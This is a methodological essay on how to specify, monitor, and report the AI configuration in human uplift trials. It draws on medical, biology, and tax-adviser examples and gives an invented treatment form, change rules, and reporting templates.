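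Merali plans a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who will do standard tasks whenever a major model comes out. The panel members will get better at using AI and at the tasks, so a simple comparison of one release with the next would count gains from practice as improvements in the models. Randomly assigning members in every round to the new model, the previous one or no AI would avoid this.

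### Whether trials are obsolete on publication

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published on 9 February 2026. Four days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Critics of uplift trials can reasonably question the value of a precise estimate for a model that most people can no longer choose. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said reviewers raise the same complaint when they ask why a study didn't try some other model. Benchmark researchers can rerun their test on a newer model, but a trial needs new participants. Another interviewee added that even a repeat with the same people six months later would be hard to compare, because they would be more used to language models.

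However, a trial can show how assistance fails, and the cause may persist with newer models. People who don't know which symptoms matter will leave some out, whichever model they use. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) builds on Bean and colleagues' trial and calls the distance between a patient's situation and a usable question the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients. It also cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms.

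Researchers who know the mechanism behind a failure know what to check in a new model. The failure may not continue, since developers can train a model to ask about missing symptoms. To find out, researchers could replay the trial's incomplete opening messages and count how often the new model asks a useful question before giving advice. This would take an afternoon and require no participants, but it couldn't show whether people would answer the question properly or follow the advice.

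Trials can also provide the data to calibrate cheaper tests. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, but these simulated users predicted real participants' results poorly. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's. Chang and colleagues instead trained a simulator on part of their human conversations. This training raised the correlation between the simulator's results and real users' accuracy by more than 20 points on questions it hadn't seen. The abstract reports this improvement for new questions, not new models, so the simulator would need to be checked against people again when a very different model appears.

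A finding of large uplift can stay valid for longer than a finding of little or none. If people with an open-weight model such as Llama 3 had performed a dangerous task much better than people without it, that help would remain available because anyone can keep the files. Later models could only add to what a determined user can do. A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date much faster because it doesn't rule out a large effect from the next model. An old null result is therefore weak evidence that a new release is safe, however large the trial was.

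## Writing the treatment into the protocol and the report

Anyone who applies an old trial's result to a new model has to know what the trial gave its participants, and can learn this only from the protocol and the report. To pre-register a trial, organisers deposit a dated protocol in a public registry before they collect any data. Kelly and colleagues also want organisers to publish the protocol's version history, and to record and justify each departure from the protocol as it happens.

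The biology trial shows why the dates matter. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 69% of the AI arm and 55% of the comparison arm successfully grew cells, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). Researchers who chose between these analyses after seeing both could have claimed a clear benefit. This team registered the trial before participants started and the statistical plan before learning who was in which arm, and the team reports the full-sample result first.

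If a protocol describes the treatment only as "an AI assistant" and the supplier updates the assistant halfway through the study, the organisers can decide afterwards which weeks to count.

### What existing checklists cover

Medical researchers have several checklists for describing a treatment. TIDieR, the Template for Intervention Description and Replication (2014), has 12 items for any kind of treatment. SPIRIT lists what a trial's protocol should contain, and CONSORT does the same for its report. Both have extensions for medical AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI (2020), and both main checklists were revised in 2025.

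| Standard | Items on the treatment | Missing for chat systems and agents |
|---|---|---|
| TIDieR | 3 and 4: materials and procedures. 5: who provides the treatment. 8: when and how much. 9: planned tailoring. 10: modifications during the study. 11 and 12: planned and actual fidelity | Anything specific to software |
| SPIRIT-AI | 11a(i)–(vi): version, choice of input data, poor inputs, human handling of inputs and users' expertise, output, use of the output in decisions | System prompt, settings, tools, memory, safeguards, and what an agent may do without approval |
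| CONSORT-AI | 5(i)–(vi): the same points for the finished trial. 19: analysis of errors. 25: access to the AI system or its code | The same |
| SPIRIT 2025 | 9b: choice of comparison. 15a: treatment and comparison in replicable detail. 15b: changes for a participant. 15c: adherence. 15d: other care allowed or forbidden | Any AI component, and updates that reach everyone at once |
| CONSORT 2025 | 10: changes to the trial. 13: treatment and comparison in replicable detail. 24a and 24b: what participants actually received | Any AI component |
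| Kelly and colleagues | Guidelines 4, 13, 14, 19, 22, 25, 29 and 33 | A guideline on specifying the AI configuration, or on what to do when it changes |
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Appendix B: training, earlier AI experience, models, safeguards, scaffolding, contamination | Exact release, settings, system prompt, changes during the study |

The medical AI extensions best fit software that takes in a scan and returns a result. Item 5(ii) of CONSORT-AI, for example, requires authors to describe how they acquired and selected the input data. In a chat, participants write the input themselves and respond to each reply, so they shape the treatment while receiving it. TIDieR's item 5, which covers the expertise and training of the person who provides the treatment, is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because the user does part of the provider's work. Item 11a(i) of SPIRIT-AI requires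 only that the protocol state which version the trial will use, although Kelly and colleagues say that SPIRIT-AI requires plans for model updates.

Both 2025 checklists require enough detail for someone else to repeat the treatment, which in principle covers everything, but they don't list which details to report for a chatbot. The biology trial's report states that the study satisfies CONSORT 2025, yet its description of the treatment lacks dated snapshots, settings and system prompts. A careful team can evidently complete the checklist and still leave out much of the AI configuration.

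Kelly and colleagues identify "treatment definition and versioning" as a gap in earlier frameworks, but they only partly address it. Their guidelines cover pre-registration (4), compliance (13), matching interfaces (14), naming the AI tool in the title (19), sharing prompts (22), justifying the comparison (25), checking whether the result is sensitive to changes in the AI system (29) and measuring AI proficiency before randomisation (33). The advice to fix the model version appears in their discussion of internal validity, and an appendix includes version and parameters in its sample disclosure wording, so a team that used only the 33 guidelines as its checklist could fail to record which release it had tested.

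STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has the right requirements on version, safeguards and elicitation (criteria 3(i) to 3(iii)), but it applies them only to benchmarks. For uplift studies, it offers provisional advice based on interviews with people who have run them. Applying the three criteria to every session of a trial would fix most of the omissions.

The interviews also suggest that participants may not discover some options for themselves. Some people in a laboratory don't know they can show a chatbot a photograph of their experiment, and others rely on it so heavily that they forget they can also search the web. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. A protocol should therefore state which features the instructions mention.

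### A completed treatment form

No single checklist is sufficient, so organisers can combine the checklists in one form and attach it to the registration. The form below is for the invented trial and uses invented dates and product details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Effect of assignment to the AI arm on the percentage of junior tax advisers, at firms considering the licence, who pass one client case in three hours. Leaving early counts as a fail. Non-use, use of another chatbot and ordinary outages don't change how a result counts. After a breakdown of the trial's own login system, the target is the result without the breakdown |
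| AI configuration | Release 4.2 of the assistant, standard licence, web version, as sold on 1 March 2027. Default settings and filters, the supplier's own system prompt, no added standing instructions. Memory off, web search and tax library on, no agent mode. The assistant stops after 40 messages |
| Access rules | A new account for each adviser, on a study laptop, during her session only. Use is optional |
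| Comparison | The same laptop and the same three hours, with the firm's usual software and web search, including AI summaries, but no AI assistant |
| Assignment | 40 advisers on each of ten working days from 1 to 12 March, half of them practised AI users. A random half of each group joins the AI arm |
| Training and instructions | No course. The AI arm reads the supplier's start-up guide within its three hours. Both arms hear the same script. Staff solve login problems, refuse questions about the case or the prompts, and record exceptions |
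| Permitted variation | Number and wording of prompts, fast or slow mode, random differences between replies, changes in appearance only, ordinary outages |
| Monitoring threshold | 100 test prompts, run on five days before the trial and every morning during it, from ten ordinary accounts. A change counts as confirmed if two runs in a row differ from the earlier average at the 5% level |
| Action on a fault | Pause both arms for up to three working days. If the fault remains, treat it as a new configuration |
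| Action on a new release, changed filter or confirmed change | Close the current period for both arms. Record the new configuration, run the test prompts again and open a new period with both arms |
| Action on withdrawal of the product | Stop, and report the completed sessions |
| Who decides | A person who has not seen the pass rates by arm |
| Definition of use | At least one prompt sent to the studied assistant. Other AI tools go in a separate record |
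| Primary analysis | Difference between the pass rates of the arms as assigned, averaged over days, with a 95% interval. If a new period opens, this analysis covers only the first, and the report gives the later result separately |
| Secondary analysis | Complier average causal effect |
| Logged | Session times, release number, mode, prompts, replies, refusals, searches, copied text, other AI use |
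| Disclosed | This form at registration. Scripts, test prompts, the case and a dated list of changes with the report. Individual logs stay private. The firm pays the list price for licences, and the supplier has no say in design or publication |

If the supplier keeps its system prompt secret, the form should record this. An entry such as "not applicable" would wrongly suggest that there was no system prompt.

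For an agent, the form would also have to list the actions it may take without approval, the files and accounts it can reach, any limit on its running time or cost, and how many copies one person may run at once. It would need a rule for counting a participant's working time while an agent works alone, a problem METR's second developer study ran into.

Here is how the same treatment might look in a vague protocol:

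> Participants in the AI arm will use a leading AI tax assistant, kept up to date throughout the study, with support from staff as needed.

"Will use" doesn't settle whether use is compulsory. "Kept up to date" lets the supplier change the treatment at any time, and "as needed" lets a helpful member of staff write an adviser's prompts for her. A repaired version answers each of these points:

> Each adviser in the AI arm may use release 4.2 of the assistant for up to three hours, through a new standard-licence account with default settings. Staff solve login problems but do not answer questions about the case or prompts. If the supplier replaces release 4.2, the organisers close the current period for both arms.

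Organisers can test an entry by giving it to two people outside the team and having each set up an account from it. If the accounts differ in a way that could affect an adviser's result, the entry is too vague.

### Rules for changes

The rows on monitoring and action resemble the predetermined change control plans that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for AI-based medical devices. A significant change to an approved device would normally require a new application to the FDA. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without applying again.

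A trial protocol can borrow this structure, and in both cases the people responsible commit themselves before they know which answer would suit them. The list of permitted variations corresponds to the described modifications, the test prompts and thresholds correspond to the testing procedure, and a statement of how each change would affect the estimate replaces the assessment of benefits and risks.

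The analogy fails in several ways. A manufacturer decides when to change its own device, whereas most trial organisers learn of an update from the supplier's notices or their own test prompts. The organisers can't list the modifications in advance, only the kinds of change that might happen and how they would respond to each. No one authorises their plan, unless a journal or funder reviews it.

The FDA wants a device to remain safe and effective, so it welcomes improvements within the plan. But in a trial of one release, an improvement changes the treatment just as much as a fault does. A manufacturer can also often test a modified scan reader on stored scans with known diagnoses, whereas researchers can't measure uplift with test prompts.

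The organisers can classify an event by first checking whether the results after it still estimate the quantity in the estimand row. If they don't, the participants are receiving a new treatment. If they do, the event is a permitted variation if the protocol allowed it, and a deviation otherwise.

| Event in the invented trial | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser switches to the slow mode | Permitted variation | Log it |
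| The supplier's service is down for 20 minutes | Permitted variation | Log it, and count the result |
| A member of staff rewrites an adviser's prompt | Deviation | Record it, and keep her result in her assigned arm |
| An adviser in the comparison arm opens a chatbot on her phone | Deviation | Record it, and keep her result in her assigned arm |
| The supplier replaces release 4.2 | New treatment | Close the period |
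| Test prompts confirm that a filter now blocks questions about trusts | New treatment | Close the period |

Deviations from the protocol can add up to a different treatment. One rewritten prompt hardly matters, but if staff rewrote prompts for half of the AI arm, the trial would estimate the effect of an assistant plus expert help. The report should therefore state how many deviations of each kind occurred in each arm.

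The same change can be a permitted variation in one trial and a new treatment in another. The arrival of GPT-5 during the biology trial was a permitted variation because the treatment was access to all frontier models from three companies. Adding GPT-5 to a trial of OpenAI's o3 alone would have created a new treatment.

Closing a period leaves less data for the primary analysis. If the supplier replaced release 4.2 after five of the ten days, that analysis would have 200 advisers instead of 400. With the same pass rates, the 95% interval for the uplift would be −2 to 26 points instead of 2 to 22. Organisers who can't accept that loss of precision should define the treatment from the start as the product with its updates, and report the average over versions. They shouldn't switch definitions once they know the results.

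Researchers should also report when and why they changed an outcome. After the sessions had ended, the biology team lowered its threshold for successful virus production from 100 billion to 20 billion viral genome copies per millilitre. It did so before learning who was in which arm, and gave its reason, so readers can judge the change. A team that had seen the results by arm could have chosen a threshold that favoured one arm.

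### System cards and secret details

AI developers usually report their own uplift trials in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The comparison arm could use the internet, and the AI arm could also use Claude with its safeguards removed.

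These facts are useful, but they don't fully describe a treatment. Paskov and colleagues cite this card as an example of published results with key details of the method withheld because of safety concerns. McCaslin and colleagues think the trial's value may be limited if outsiders can't scrutinise how Anthropic ran it. Repeating the trial would require the exact settings, prompts and tools, any training or message limits, and a definition of the permitted internet use.

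The internet is harder to define in a protocol than it seems. McCaslin and colleagues give an example, attributed to Anthropic, of a comparison condition limited to "2023 level online resources". Now that searches return AI summaries, opening a browser is not enough to recreate that condition. The organisers would have to list the blocked features and the permitted sites, as the biology trial did.

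A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said it is often very hard to tell from a model card what an uplift study did. The interviewee couldn't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

Safety justifies withholding much less than this. A working prompt for weapons planning or a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker. But the session length, number of participants, hours of training, message cap and status of the safeguards would help almost nobody do harm, so most of the treatment form could be public even for a dangerous task. Developers may have commercial reasons for withholding some of the rest, and they should state those reasons instead of citing safety.

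For details that really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and printing that party's statement in the model report. The statement is most useful if it lists the documents the reviewers saw and what they checked in them. Kelly and colleagues describe four levels of transparency, with independent verification third, above disclosure and sharing. They want the strength of a causal claim to depend on the level a study reaches.

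A sealed protocol lets organisers keep a plan secret and later show that they had fixed it by registration. They run the full document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string. The organisers publish the string at registration and keep the document private. A reviewer who later receives the document can recompute the string and confirm that nobody has altered the text. The organisers should add a long random code to the document before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise discover the contents of a short document by hashing likely wordings until one matched the published string.

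A matching string proves that the text has not changed since it was sealed, but not that the team followed it, so the reviewer also needs the session logs. A dishonest team could also seal several protocols and later open only the one that fits its results. To prevent this, the registry entry should commit the team to a single sealed document, and the reviewer should search for others.

The biology trial protected its random draw in a related way. An independent statistician took random numbers from a public source run by the US standards institute, at times registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security also assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, each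 had a representative on the board. The board was therefore not fully independent of companies with an interest in the result, although according to the report, funders had no authority over the design.

Outside researchers also have to negotiate access. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can secure the right to publish, but how much a team can obtain depends on its bargaining power with the developer. A team that relies on the developer for access to an unreleased model has little of that power. It should settle publication rights before the first session, when it can still withdraw.

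### A claim no wider than the trial

Kelly and colleagues provide a sentence template for reporting a result. Slightly reworded, it reads:

> In [population and task], assignment to [form of AI access] changed [outcome] by an estimated [effect and interval] over [period], compared with [alternative]. Claims beyond [scope] need further evidence.

For the invented trial, assuming that the assistant didn't change, the organisers could write:

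> The study randomly assigned 400 junior tax advisers to two groups, which worked on the same client case in sessions from 1 to 12 March 2027. One group had optional use of release 4.2 of the assistant for three hours, with default settings and no training course. The other group had their usual software and web search, including AI summaries. Assignment to the assistant group raised the pass rate by an estimated 12 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 22). Claims about later releases, trained advisers or other kinds of tax case need further evidence.

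This wording is clumsier than "AI makes tax advisers 30% more likely to pass", but the shorter claim leaves out every condition the result depends on. To use the template, the organisers must also choose which effect the sentence reports. "Assignment to" indicates the intention-to-treat effect, so the complier average causal effect needs its own sentence.

The p-value of this result is about 0.015, which is above the stricter threshold of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues prefer. They would also replace "significant" and "not significant" with labels ranging from "suggestive" to "very strong". The invented trial would presumably count as suggestive, which seems about right for an interval from almost zero to 22 points.

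Readers can also use the template to test published claims. According to the abstract of the biology trial, mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This phrase omits the 95% interval for the main result, which the template's slot for the effect requires and which is wide enough to include a large benefit.

The template has no place for changes to the treatment during the study, so researchers whose trial spanned an update could fill in every bracket and still mislead readers. Organisers should add a clause such as "60% of participants had sessions before the update of 8 March".

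### The burden on small teams

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some teams will find their guidelines demanding. The sample size alone shows how demanding. They advise planning for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4, meaning a difference between the arms of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and testing it at the 0.005 level. For an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, the number of people needed in each arm is

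n = 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the standardised effect, 2.81 corresponds to the 0.005 level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. This gives a total of about 330 people for an effect of 0.4 and 590 for an effect of 0.3. With 110 people, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, a study could detect only an effect of about 0.7.

Kelly and colleagues argue against a lighter version for small teams because the guidelines depend on one another. For example, pre-registering an analysis gives little protection if the team can leave out some of its outcomes. They would rather make compliance easier with templates, sample-size calculators and training.

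Their argument is sound for causal claims, since a trial with too few people can't support one however well it describes the treatment. It is weaker when applied to the description itself, which is useful whatever the size of the trial. If a study of 40 people keeps an exact record of its AI configuration, it can later join a pooled analysis, because researchers can tell which other studies it resembles. Filling in the form takes a few days of work and no extra participants.

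A team that can't complete the whole form should start with what it can't reconstruct later: the release identifier and date of every session, the full text of any prompts and scripts it wrote, and the rule for responding to a change. If it kept the records, it can estimate the complier effect or describe the comparison arm more fully after the trial.

Nobody has yet shown that following the 33 guidelines improves a trial. Kelly and colleagues state that the framework hasn't been through systematic community review or a pilot, and that its adaptations for AI are among the parts that most need testing. The treatment form above hasn't been tested either. Researchers could test both quite cheaply by writing up each of a set of finished trials with and without the form, then randomly assigning reviewers to one version. Each reviewer would try to set up the same AI configuration from the text,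 and the researchers would count how many got it right.
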